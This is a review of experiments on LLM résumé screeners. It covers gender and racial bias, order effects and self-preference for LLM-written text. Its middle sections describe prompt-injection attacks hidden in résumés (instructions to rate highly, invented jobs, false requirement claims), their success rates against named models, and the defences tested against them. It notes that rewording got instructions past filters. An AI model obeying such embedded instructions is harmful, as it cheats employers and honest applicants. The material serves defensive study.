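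Male versions received higher estimates on average in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences between racial groups varied more from model to model. The advantage for men is the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found in every recent model with a clear gender gap, but the two experiments changed different things. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 300 résumés and four of the models, in which they combined male and female names with both sets of descriptive words. This let them split the gap in two:

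total gap = effect of name, title and pronouns + effect of descriptive words.

For Llama in the role of ordinary recruiter, the total was 3.67%, of which 1.33 points came from the name, title and pronouns and 2.34 from the descriptive words. For GPT-4o-mini, the name, title and pronouns contributed −0.41%, which is not distinguishable from zero, so its apparent preference for men came mainly from the descriptive words. A male name, title and pronouns significantly raised the estimate in three of the four models when they played the ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they played the senior expert.

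Names can also be a weak signal. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 inferred that a user was Black in 99.3% of cases when the user said so directly, but in only 8.6% to 35.6% when the only cue was a name. Gaebler and colleagues chose names with strong racial associations and asked the models to identify the applicant's race. In most cases, the models' answers agreed with the race the name was meant to signal more than 90% of the time. A small effect of names may therefore mean either that race did not affect the model's output or that the model never inferred race from the name.

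Comparing two names also misses any effect that both have. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared the same résumés with and without names. Adding either a male or a female name led one Gemini model to rate an underqualified candidate lower and one Claude model to rate a well-qualified candidate higher. Similarly, adding a sentence to a résumé might change its score regardless of what the sentence says.

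### Ratings, decisions and rankings

Differences between models can't explain all the conflicting results. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé studies of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

The results differ partly because researchers ask the models for different kinds of answers. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.16 points higher on average, and DeepSeek-V3 was one of the models that favoured them. But in Keita and colleagues' experiment, a DeepSeek model playing the ordinary recruiter estimated a 1.47% higher salary for men than for women when only the name, title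 and pronouns differed. A model could rate a woman as the better candidate and still suggest lower pay, perhaps because its training text reflects existing pay gaps.

The form of the answer also determines which changes a researcher can see. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) compared six forms of assessment on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They weakened résumés by removing required qualifications and strengthened them by adding preferred ones. When they removed three requirements, the average score out of 100 fell in 93% to 100% of jobs, depending on the model, but the rate of "shortlist" answers fell in only 14% to 86% of jobs. For a software engineering job, the MiniMax-M3 model lowered its score from 72.0 to 59.5 and still shortlisted the weaker résumé every time. A yes-or-no test would have shown no effect in that case, so it could also miss a real effect of added text.

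Rankings and direct comparisons have a different weakness: the order of the résumés affects the result. Roy and colleagues asked four models to choose between a stronger and a weaker résumé. All four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best when it came last.

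Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found an order effect in the opposite direction. In lists of four, the first candidate gained about 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic difference they estimated. Researchers therefore can't correct for order by assuming that models favour the top or the bottom of a list, and need to put each résumé in every position equally often.

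Vohra and Ravikiran mainly wanted to find out whether switching from ratings to rankings could reverse a bias. Lukk (2026) had seen this happen when models allocated charitable aid. The models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings, and changed only the names. They found no reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

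Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no hiring test was fairly precise. The racial gap was 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.5 to +0.2. That rules out an average gap of one point, the size Gao and colleagues found for Qwen3.5-397B, which both teams tested. However, an average over five models can hide a gap in one of them, and the test used only 12 base profiles for each type of decision.

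When all four candidates had the same profile under different names, every model ranked them equal, as the instructions allowed. The models did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show a hidden racial preference. The models may also have detected the test. When asked what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the candidates also differed in quality. Researchers who put two nearly identical résumés side by side to test an added sentence could also get ties, and the models could detect the test.

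### How much the wording of the prompt matters

Studies appear to disagree about how much prompt wording matters. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions...*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) had models write emails telling applicants whether they had been accepted. The models favoured White over Hispanic applicants, but acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of the prompt. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompt four times and saw little change, and Vohra and Ravikiran found that two rewordings had no effect in hiring.

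Adding information seems to matter more than rephrasing the same request. The large changes that Karvonen and Marks found came from new material, such as a company description or a stricter acceptance standard. Direct instructions to be fair are less reliable. Gaps were near zero when Karvonen and Marks used such instructions in a simple setting, but the instructions failed in their detailed setting. In the Japanese experiment, an instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference.

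Uneven sampling can also look like an effect of wording. At first, one of Vohra and Ravikiran's reworded prompts seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points relative to White applicants. They traced this to their sampling rule, which had assigned weaker applications to Black names more often than to White names. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. A test of résumé text could have the same problem if the added sentence appeared more often on stronger résumés.

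### From a bare model to a commercial screener

In most of these experiments, researchers sent résumés to a model with their own prompt. A commercial screener adds other steps, which can remove a bias or introduce a new problem. Hoffstedde and colleagues found that replacing the applicant's name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the advantage for women. A gap found in a model tested alone might therefore not exist in a product like Eightfold's, whose parser deletes names before scoring. But after the replacement, GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of requests, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. These refusals would not have appeared if the model and the name filter had been tested separately.

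Deleting names does not remove every clue to race. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added a line mentioning an alumni network at either a historically Black or a mostly White university. When the prompt included details about Meta, models favoured candidates from the historically Black universities. A vendor's tool that hides names could still have a racial gap, which a test that only varies names would miss.

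The employer's selection rules matter too. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff score that best matched each model's yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100, so the same cutoff would be strict with one model and lenient with another. They argue that employers should test the whole configured system, including its prompt, form of assessment and selection rules, and repeat the test when any of these change.

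An experiment on a bare model can show that a name affects the model's output under a known prompt. This is useful evidence about a component that a product might contain, but it can't show how often a particular product makes the same error. Finding no effect in the model also doesn't rule out one in the product. The experiments leave out the recruiter, who may overrule the software.

### Applying the method to résumé text

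Researchers can change a sentence as easily as a name, and with thousands of pairs they can detect differences of a point or less. The name experiments also provide ways to check the results. Roy and colleagues sent each résumé to each model 20 times, which shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps of known size to some of their data. They estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. Researchers who run a check like this and find no effect can state how large an effect they might have missed.

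The second experiment by Keita and colleagues comes close to testing manipulability. They kept the name, title and pronouns fixed and replaced the female-coded descriptive words with male-coded ones. The salary estimate rose in all eight combinations of model and role, by 1.03% to 2.85%, although the applicant's work history, education and skills had not changed. Some of the phrases, such as "business leader", could be read as evidence of seniority, so part of the increase may reflect a reasonable reading of the résumé.

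## Laboratory experiments with injected instructions, keywords and AI-written text

Researchers have also tested text that applicants might add to influence a screener. They give an LLM the same application with and without the extra text, or in two wordings, and compare the ratings or ranks. The text ranges from direct instructions to a summary that another LLM has polished. Some of it has almost no effect, while some moves an applicant from the bottom half of a ranking nearly to the top.

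### Four kinds of added text

Mu and colleagues started with 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job postings in 14 fields. To make the applications plausible, they used an embedding model to match each profile with similar jobs, then drew 150 pairs at random. An LLM rated each pair on a three-level scale from no match to strong match, first with the original profile and then with altered versions of it.

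The four kinds of alteration were an instruction to rate the applicant highly, keywords from the posting, an invented job, and false statements that the employer had relaxed its requirements. The table shows how often the rating rose by at least one level, averaged over the four places in the profile where the text appeared.

| Model and setting | Instruction | Keywords | Invented job | False requirements |
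|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT OSS 120B, low reasoning | 16.2% | 8.5% | 21.3% | 74.1% |
| GPT OSS 120B, high reasoning | 11.9% | 7.3% | 28.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
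| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 23.3% | 14.3% | 32.8% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 32.5% | 22.5% | 46.2% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.9% | 18.5% | 38.0% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 9.2% | 26.8% | 49.0% |

False requirements usually worked best and keywords worst. The weak result for keywords may not carry over to software that counts matching terms.

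The kinds of manipulation are hard to compare directly. The text about requirements was much longer than the instruction and also told the model to rate the applicant highly, so it combined two kinds. The invented job came with a claim that the applicant matched the posting perfectly. One of the four places had the highest success rate in only four of the 12 rows, although Mu and colleagues describe it as consistently the most effective.

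Averaged over all conditions, manipulation succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning and 21% of the time with high reasoning, the highest and lowest rates among the models tested. More reasoning made little difference for GPT OSS 120B, where the rate went from 30% to 29%. Mu and colleagues suggest that the GPT-5 models are vulnerable because their safety training rewards helpful answers whenever the output itself is harmless, but this doesn't explain why more reasoning made GPT-5 Mini so much harder to manipulate.

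Differences between models are hard to interpret because the models' ratings differed before any text was added. In a sample of 463 pairs without added text, the DeepSeek model rated 34% as strong matches and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 1%. About a third of the DeepSeek model's ratings therefore had no room to rise. The experiment also had no condition with neutral added text, and the models ran at their default settings, which allow answers to vary between runs. Some of the increases may therefore have come from the presence of extra text, whatever it said, or from chance.

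The overall result is unlikely to be due to chance, judging by a comparison with human ratings. Three people with experience of hiring software staff rated 61 of the pairs and unanimously rejected 19. Without added text, the models rejected 94.7% of these clearly unsuitable applicants. With the added text, they rated 42.2% as potential or strong matches, which is a large change, although the sample is small.

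For three of the four kinds, the models also received the formatting code that would hide the text from a reader, which could have made the manipulation easier for a model to detect. A recruiter's software might remove only the code, or the text as well, so success rates in a complete hiring system could be higher or lower.

### Moving up a ranking

In a computational linguistics conference paper published in July 2026, Baxi and colleagues tested whether added text helps an applicant overtake others. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked pools of ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job that required five years of experience. All applicants in the equal pools had the same experience, while the mixed pools had five applicants with ten years and five with five years.

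The researchers added either a sentence of praise or an explicit instruction to favour the applicant. The table gives the results when only one résumé contained the text. Rank gain is the average number of places the applicant moved up, and the success rate is the share of rounds in which the applicant's rank improved.

| Pool and applicant | Model | Praise: rank gain | Praise: success | Instruction: rank gain | Instruction: success |
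|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pool (5 years) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.158 | 86.2% | 4.086 | 85.4% |
| Equal pool (5 years) | GPT-4o-mini | 0.638 | 7.4% | 2.364 | 59.7% |
| Mixed pool, stronger | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.456 | 59.2% | 1.964 | 79.0% |
| Mixed pool, weaker | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.038 | 41.0% | 6.496 | 93.2% |
| Mixed pool, stronger | GPT-4o-mini | 0.112 | 13.6% | 1.028 | 49.0% |
| Mixed pool, weaker | GPT-4o-mini | −0.044 | 6.8% | 2.636 | 45.6% |

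Ten equal applicants have an average rank of 5.5, so an applicant who always moved to first place would gain 4.5 places on average, the largest gain possible. With DeepSeek, adding a sentence of praise produced a gain of 4.2 places and adding an instruction produced 4.1, so either was enough to put an applicant at or near the top.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that added text is less effective on average when applicants differ in quality, and that it occasionally lets a weaker applicant overtake a stronger one. Most of their results fit this conclusion, but the effect of instructions on DeepSeek does not. With instructions, weaker applicants gained 6.5 places and succeeded in 93.2% of DeepSeek's rounds, compared with 2.0 places and 79.0% for stronger applicants. The average gain across the two groups was 4.2 places, slightly more than in the equal pool.

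Weaker applicants gained more places, largely because they started lower in the ranking. If the model normally ranks the five stronger applicants first, their average rank is third, so they can gain at most two places on average. One of the five is already first and cannot rise, which limits the group's success rate to 80%. The weaker applicants start at eighth on average and can gain up to seven places. Both groups came close to these limits.

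Five applicants in a pool of ten can't have an average rank worse than eighth, so a gain of 6.5 places means the weaker applicants finished at about 1.5 or better on average. One sentence therefore cancelled out a five-year difference in experience almost every time, which is a more serious result than "occasionally" suggests.

GPT-4o-mini was harder to manipulate, especially with praise. In the equal pool, praise improved the applicant's rank in only 7.4% of rounds, yet the average gain across all rounds was 0.638 places. For both figures to be right, the applicant would have had to rise at least 8.6 places on average in the successful rounds, which is nearly the whole length of the list, so one of the figures may be wrong.

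The researchers did not hide the added text, so these results concern only its content. They also used a single job, and the applicants differed in quality only by years of experience. Real applicants differ in many ways, which could make an added sentence less important or harder for the model to discount.

### When many applicants add text

Baxi and colleagues also added the text to several résumés in the same pool. With DeepSeek, the rank gain fell steadily as more applicants' résumés contained the text, and both measures approached zero once about 80% did. The effect of instructions to GPT-4o-mini followed the same pattern. In mixed pools, instructions helped weaker applicants most when few of them used one, and the benefit shrank as more did.

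Simple arithmetic explains much of the decline. Suppose that k of ten equal applicants add text, and that the model ranks all of them above everyone else. They share the first k places, so their average rank is (k + 1)/2. Without any added text it would have been 5.5. Their rank gain is

5.5 − (k + 1)/2 = (10 − k)/2.

If one of the ten applicants adds the text, that applicant gains 4.5 places on average. If five add it, they gain an average of 2.5 places each, and if eight do, only one. If all ten add it, nobody gains. The text may influence the model as strongly in each case, but as more applicants add it, fewer are left to overtake.

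Manipulation can still do harm when the rank gain is near zero, because the measure compares each applicant's rank with their rank in a pool where nobody manipulates. Under the same assumption, applicants who add nothing drop by k/2 places on average. If eight of the ten add text, the other two fall from an average rank of 5.5 to 9.5. The last applicant to add text would move from tenth place to an average of 5.5, a gain of 4.5 places, which is the same as the first applicant's gain. The incentive to add text would therefore stay as strong as the practice spread, and honest applicants would lose more. Baxi and colleagues did not measure these losses, so their size with a real model is unknown.

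Real applicant pools are probably closer to the other end of the range. If the rate of manipulation is as low as the 1% that Zhang and colleagues found, applicants who try it compete mainly against people who don't.

### What defences cost honest applicants

Mu and colleagues tested two defences. One adds a line to the prompt that tells the model to reject anyone who tries to cheat. The other is further training, or fine-tuning, on 10,000 general examples, none of which involved résumés. They inserted an unrelated instruction into the text of each example and trained the model to point it out instead of obeying it. They also measured how each defence changed the model's decisions about applicants who had not tried to cheat.

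| Defence | Manipulations that succeeded | Unaltered applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| Line in the prompt | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% |

Using both defences reduced successful manipulation by 26.3 percentage points, but it also reduced acceptance of unaltered applicants by 19.4 points, or 42% of those the model had previously accepted. If 1,000 people applied and ten of them manipulated their résumés, the defences would prevent about three successful manipulations. Among the other 990 applicants, the model would reject about 190 whom it would otherwise have accepted.

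Mu and colleagues call these false rejections, which assumes that the model's original decisions were right, but some of the applicants may not have deserved acceptance. Human judgement can't easily settle which ones did, since the three raters agreed on whether an applicant was suitable in only 25 of the 61 pairs. Even so, an employer who switched on both defences would reject many more honest applicants than cheats.

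The line in the prompt had almost no effect on false requirements, which still succeeded 81% of the time. The model may not have recognised them as cheating, because they looked like information about the job. Fine-tuning lowered the rate to 55%, and the two defences together lowered it to 41%. These results appear to come from one small model, Qwen3 8B, which had the same 46.2% acceptance rate in another part of the study. The line in the prompt worked much better with other models, lowering the average success rate of attacks from 39% to 12% with GPT-4o mini and from 91% to 46% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning. Mu and colleagues do not report how many honest applicants those models would have rejected.

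Another approach leaves the model unchanged and alters how the software presents the résumé. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) compared two versions, filtering and channel separation. Filtering removes suspicious text before the model receives it. Channel separation puts the whole résumé in a marked block, and the employer's instructions tell the model to treat everything in the block as information to assess, never as commands.

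Barach tested both on 104 synthetic documents, 72 of which contained an injected instruction. An attack counted as successful only if the screener followed the instruction, or if the instruction raised the score by more than ten points out of 100 or moved the applicant into the top category, compared with the same résumé without it. This standard is useful because text that changes no decision does the employer little harm.

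Without a defence, every injected instruction succeeded. With all the filters on, 16.7% still did, mostly because rewording the instruction got it past a filter that looked for known phrases. With channel separation alone, none succeeded.

The last result provides very little evidence about LLMs, because the screener in this benchmark is a short program rather than an LLM. The program always follows instructions outside the marked block and always ignores those inside it, so channel separation had to work perfectly. Barach acknowledges this and calls tests on real models the most important next step. The results for the filters are more informative, although they also depend on documents and instructions that Barach wrote.

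The detector found 68 of the 72 injected instructions and raised no false alarms on the 32 clean documents. With so few clean documents, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 9%. If 1% of applicants manipulated their résumés, a detector with that error rate would flag about nine honest applicants for every dishonest one. All four missed instructions were visible. Barach argues that this gives applicants a trade-off, since hidden text is easier for software to catch and visible text is easier for a recruiter to notice.

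### Tests of newer models

Many of the models in these experiments are now old. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in 2024, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 2025. Some employers may still use older models because they are cheap, but the success rates are a poor guide to software built on current models.

In the most recent test, from November 2026, Roy and colleagues compared ratings and rankings and also examined whether the same four LLMs would follow instructions from people with no authority to give them. Without safeguards, about 96% of the requests embedded in résumés succeeded, so newer models are evidently not safe by default.

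The researchers then separated the résumé from the instructions, much as Barach proposes, and gave the model explicit rules about who could change a decision. Compliance with requests in résumés fell below 6%. This is good evidence that the approach works on real models, although compliance did not fall to 0% as it did in Barach's simulation. The effect varied between models.

Unlike the other experiments, Roy and colleagues' experiment took into account that an employer may want some people to be able to override the screener. For example, an HR administrator might be allowed to waive a degree requirement for a particular applicant, while an ordinary recruiter is not. A defence that blocked every such request would stop the administrator too, so Roy and colleagues had the application give the model each user's permissions. Compliance with unauthorised requests from inside the company fell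 from about 65% to 1%.

They also found that an embedded instruction could distort the model's account of an applicant without changing the decision. The model still rejected the applicant, but its stated reasons or its assessment of individual qualifications might no longer match the résumé. Barach's outcome measure and the ratings that Mu and colleagues used could both miss this distortion, which matters if a recruiter later relies on the model's summary.

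Separating résumés from instructions does not protect against false qualifications, however, because the list of skills stays in the marked block and the screener is supposed to consider it. Zhang and colleagues found that more than 90% of hidden injections in real résumés contained no instructions, so the best-tested defence addresses the less common kind of manipulation.

### Text written by an LLM

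Applicants can also change their wording without adding instructions or false claims. Many now ask an LLM to write or improve their applications, and the employer may use the same LLM to assess them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether models favour their own writing.

The experiment used 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs were in wide use. Each model wrote a new version of the opening summary, using only the rest of the résumé. The same model then judged whether its own summary or the human one was better. After statistical controls for features such as length, tone and complexity, the larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82%.

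These percentages are the probability that the model chooses its own summary minus the probability that it chooses the other one. A model with no preference would score zero. GPT-4o's self-preference of 82% means that it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human-written one about 9% of the time.

A model may favour its own summaries over human-written ones because it recognises its own style, because it favours any LLM's writing, or because its summaries are better. The statistical controls capture only part of what makes a summary good, so Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to compare summaries. The models tended to choose their own even when the human raters preferred the original.

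Self-preference was much weaker in comparisons between LLMs. After the same controls, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 12% and to LLaMA 3.3-70B's by 15.5%. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and LLaMA showed little preference either way. Much of the models' preference for their own summaries over human ones may therefore come from a general preference for LLM-written text.

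Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on hiring. Applicants who used the employer's model to write their summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than those with human-written summaries. But each pool of ten contained two versions of the same five people, competing for four places. Because both versions of a person had identical qualifications, even a slight preference for one style could decide which made the shortlist. The advantage would probably be smaller among applicants who differed in experience and skills.

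Two simple changes reduced the models' preference for their own writing. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text lowered this preference from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for LLaMA. Letting two small models vote alongside the main one lowered it to 30% and 23%, respectively. Small models may be less biased partly because they are worse at judging text, so an employer would need to check whether the vote still picked good applicants.

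Xu and colleagues tested models that are now old, and those models compared only the summary sections of résumés. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and showed them more of the application. Eleven LLMs wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, then scored the CV alone, the letter alone and the two together on a scale of 1 to 10. They scored each four times, for a total of 414,000 evaluations.

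When the models were given only the letter, letters written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and those by the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.53 points below it. When the models were also given the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points, and GPT-4o-mini's letters went from 0.44 points above the average to 0.05 below it. This suggests that the large preferences Xu and colleagues measured might also have been smaller if the models had been given whole résumés.

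Self-preference persisted in some of the newer models. With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an advantage of 0.22 points and GPT-5-mini gave its own letters an advantage of 0.19 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no self-preference.

Small differences in score can still change who makes a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues divided the candidates for each job into a stronger and a weaker half, based on their CV scores, then gave the stronger half letters written by one model and the weaker half letters written by another. When both halves used the same model, around 8% of the stronger candidates lost their place in the top half. In the worst combination of different models, that share was 7.3 percentage points higher, or nearly double, which amounts to about 1.8 more candidates out of 25. This is an extreme case, because real applicants' choice of model would not match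 their qualifications so closely.

The two writer models that did worst were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. Pagan and colleagues included them to represent applicants who can't pay for a better model. The experiment can't separate the effect of running a model locally from the effect of its size, but an applicant limited to such a model would be at a disadvantage either way.

The strongest predictor of the score evaluators gave a letter was how closely its meaning matched the job advertisement, with nearly three times the weight of the next feature, readability. Measurable features of the text explained almost as much of the variation in scores as knowing which model had written it. This evidence is correlational because the researchers did not vary each feature separately. They told the writing models not to invent credentials. However, a letter can match an advertisement more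 closely either by describing relevant experience clearly or by exaggerating it, and the similarity measure does not distinguish between the two.

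## Hidden text in real applications: measurements, surveys and reported cases

How much manipulation matters to employers depends partly on how many applicants attempt it. Estimates range from about 1% of résumés, when researchers examined the files, to 41% of job seekers, when a survey asked people what they had done.

### Nearly 200,000 résumés

Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 résumés for hidden text. The résumés came from hireEZ, a recruiting software company, which removed names and contact details before the analysis. Of these, 83,277 came from hireEZ's system for matching applicants to jobs and covered July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several providers' applicant tracking systems and covered July 2019 to December 2025.

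The researchers' software flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. The rate was 1.19% in the matching set and 0.91% in the ATS set. An LLM then sorted the hidden passages by content. In 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the matching set and 95.7% in the ATS set, the hidden text contained qualifications and no instruction. Most often it was a list of skills, but some applicants hid a description of a job or a certificate, and others copied the employer's requirements word for word.

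These percentages imply that only about 140 of the résumés, or one in 1,400, contained an instruction. In Duke University's announcement of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Kingery (2026) writes that at least 1% of résumés contained "hidden instructions", which is more than ten times too high.

The count is also weak evidence about applicants' honesty, because the researchers did not check whether people had the skills listed in their hidden text, and some may have had all of them. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates without knowing that they contained hidden text. In *Can AI 'prompt-injections' actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025), Max Leaming, who heads data science at ManpowerGroup, said that recruiters or résumé-sending services might add the text, since recruiters earn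 money when an application succeeds.

### How the detectors work and how often they are right

The detector behind the 1% figure first uses simple rules to check each piece of text in a PDF for very small type, a colour close to the background, and signs that the text leaves almost no visible mark on the page. About 2% of résumés fail one of these checks. An LLM then reads only the suspicious passages and judges whether each is a deliberate attempt to influence screening or an accident.

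A second detector has a model compare the page images with the extracted text. It can catch tricks that the rules do not cover, but it takes about 25 seconds and costs 1.3 cents per résumé. The rule-based detector takes just over a second and costs a hundredth of a cent, so Zhang and colleagues used it for the full count.

They compared the two detectors on 62,029 résumés from the matching set and reviewed samples by hand.

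| Result | Résumés | Reviewed by hand | Deliberate hidden text found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the rule-based detector flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the image detector flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

A detector's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The rule-based detector flagged 793 résumés. All of the 517 that both detectors flagged were probably correct, along with 60% of the other 276, so its precision is

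(517 + 0.60 × 276) / 793 = 86.1%.

The same calculation gives 92.7% for the image detector. The rule-based detector's false alarms included decorative text and fragments of watermarks. The image detector sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden.

Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound because the detectors may miss some hidden text. However, about 14% of the rule-based detector's flags were wrong, which inflates the estimate. In the table, the two errors roughly cancel. The rule-based detector flagged 793 résumés, and the manual review suggests that about 724 of those flagged by either detector contained deliberate hidden text.

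The larger uncertainty is how many résumés with hidden text both detectors missed. Finding none in 100 unflagged résumés is compatible with a rate of up to 3% among all unflagged résumés, which would add about 1,800 cases and bring the overall rate to around 4%. A much higher rate is very unlikely. If 10% of the unflagged résumés contained hidden text, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 would be less than one in 30,000.

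The manual review did not cover the ATS set, so the detector's precision on older résumés is unknown. The review also left out about a quarter of the matching set, mainly because the image detector timed out on long documents.

General-purpose detectors for prompt injection did badly on the same material. The researchers assembled 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. One tool found seven of the 100 and another found five. A third found 87, but it also flagged nearly every other résumé. These tools check only the text, and a hidden list of skills is worded like a visible one.

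hireEZ did more than supply the data. One of the researchers works there, Chen was its chief AI scientist when it collected the résumés, and both detectors now run in its products. The team published its code, but privacy rules and contracts prevent it from releasing the résumés, so outsiders can't check the count. A company that screens résumés may benefit if the threat looks large, though 1% is hardly an alarming figure.

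The researchers did not test whether the hidden text worked. Their data contained no hiring decisions, and they chose not to experiment on live systems because doing so might have harmed applicants. Neil Gong, another member of the team, told Kingery that a few years ago such attacks "would have been completely effective", but the study contains no evidence for this.

### Whether the practice is growing

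In the data, the prevalence of hidden text rose and then fell, whereas according to the abstract it "has increased noticeably over the past one to two years". In the ATS set, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025, back within its earlier range. In the matching set, it fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

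A single month's rate is not very informative. The matching set has about 5,000 résumés a month, so if the true rate stayed at 1.2%, the measured rate would often vary between 0.9% and 1.5%. The decline is more convincing because it appears in both sets.

Kingery reports that "the numbers rose sevenfold" between July 2024 and November 2025, apparently referring to the estimated number of résumés with hidden text passing through hireEZ's matching system each month. Since the share of résumés with hidden text fell by a third, a sevenfold increase would mean that the system was handling roughly ten times as many résumés overall. The increase makes more work for whoever has to catch hidden text, but it doesn't mean that applicants had become more likely to use it.

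Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024, and that applicants then became more cautious as employers caught on, but their data can't confirm either explanation. If each half-year contributed about the same number of résumés to the ATS set, the rise in 2024 amounts to nearly 90 extra résumés. The whole set contains only about 45 with instructions, so most of the increase was probably in hidden keywords and other qualifications. The mix of employers may also have changed, and some applicants may have moved to hiding places that the rules don't check. ManpowerGroup found a candidate who had hidden more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a photograph, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report.

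Hidden keywords are older than LLM screening. The 2019 résumés already contained them, and Schneier (2023), in *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font*, described the trick as a way to fool programs that rely on simple pattern matching. Applicants copied a list of keywords, or the whole job advertisement, into the résumé in white text. Fortune (2024) reported in December that the trick had "been around for years". An applicant who hides a list of skills may therefore be trying to fool a keyword search rather than an LLM.

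### The 41% figure

Surveys suggest that the practice is far more common. The most often repeated figure comes from *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), a survey announcement by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software. The company surveyed 2,900 job seekers in four countries, including 1,200 in the United States. Of the Americans, 41% admitted to using "prompt injections, hidden text designed to bypass AI filters", and 52% of the rest were considering it. Together, the two groups would make up 72% of the Americans surveyed.

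The announcement does not give the wording of the question or explain how Greenhouse recruited the respondents. Both matter because many job seekers have probably never heard the term "prompt injection". The figure was still repeated elsewhere. Paoli (2025), in *Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters*, added that the practice was most common in IT, at 65%, and in banking or finance, at 54%. The Interview Guys, a career-advice site, used the figure in the headline *41% of Job Seekers Are Hiding Secret Text in Their Resumes*, although the site doubts the number in the article and points out that Greenhouse sells software to detect hidden text.

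Greenhouse found a very different result on its own platform. The company handles about 300 million applications a year and estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick of this kind. Zhang and colleagues found a similar rate using different data and a different method.

ManpowerGroup reports a higher rate. According to The Star, the company finds hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, or about 10% of those it scans with AI. Leaming told Dodds that the 10% applied to résumés scanned by a new system, and that the overall share was probably in single digits. Part of the difference may come from what the company counts. In the hireEZ data, the LLM classified only about half of the résumés that broke a visual rule as deliberate, so a company that counts all hidden text will get a higher figure than one that counts only deliberate cases.

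| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, matching set | Résumés with hidden text judged deliberate, 2024–2025 | 1.19% |
| Zhang and colleagues, ATS set | The same, 2019–2025 | 0.91% |
| Greenhouse's platform, in The Star | Résumés containing a trick, first half of 2025 | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup, in The Star | Résumés scanned with AI that contain hidden text | About 10% |
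| Greenhouse, survey of job seekers | US job seekers who say they have used hidden text | 41% |
| Greenhouse, survey of hiring managers | US hiring managers who say they have caught it | 22% |

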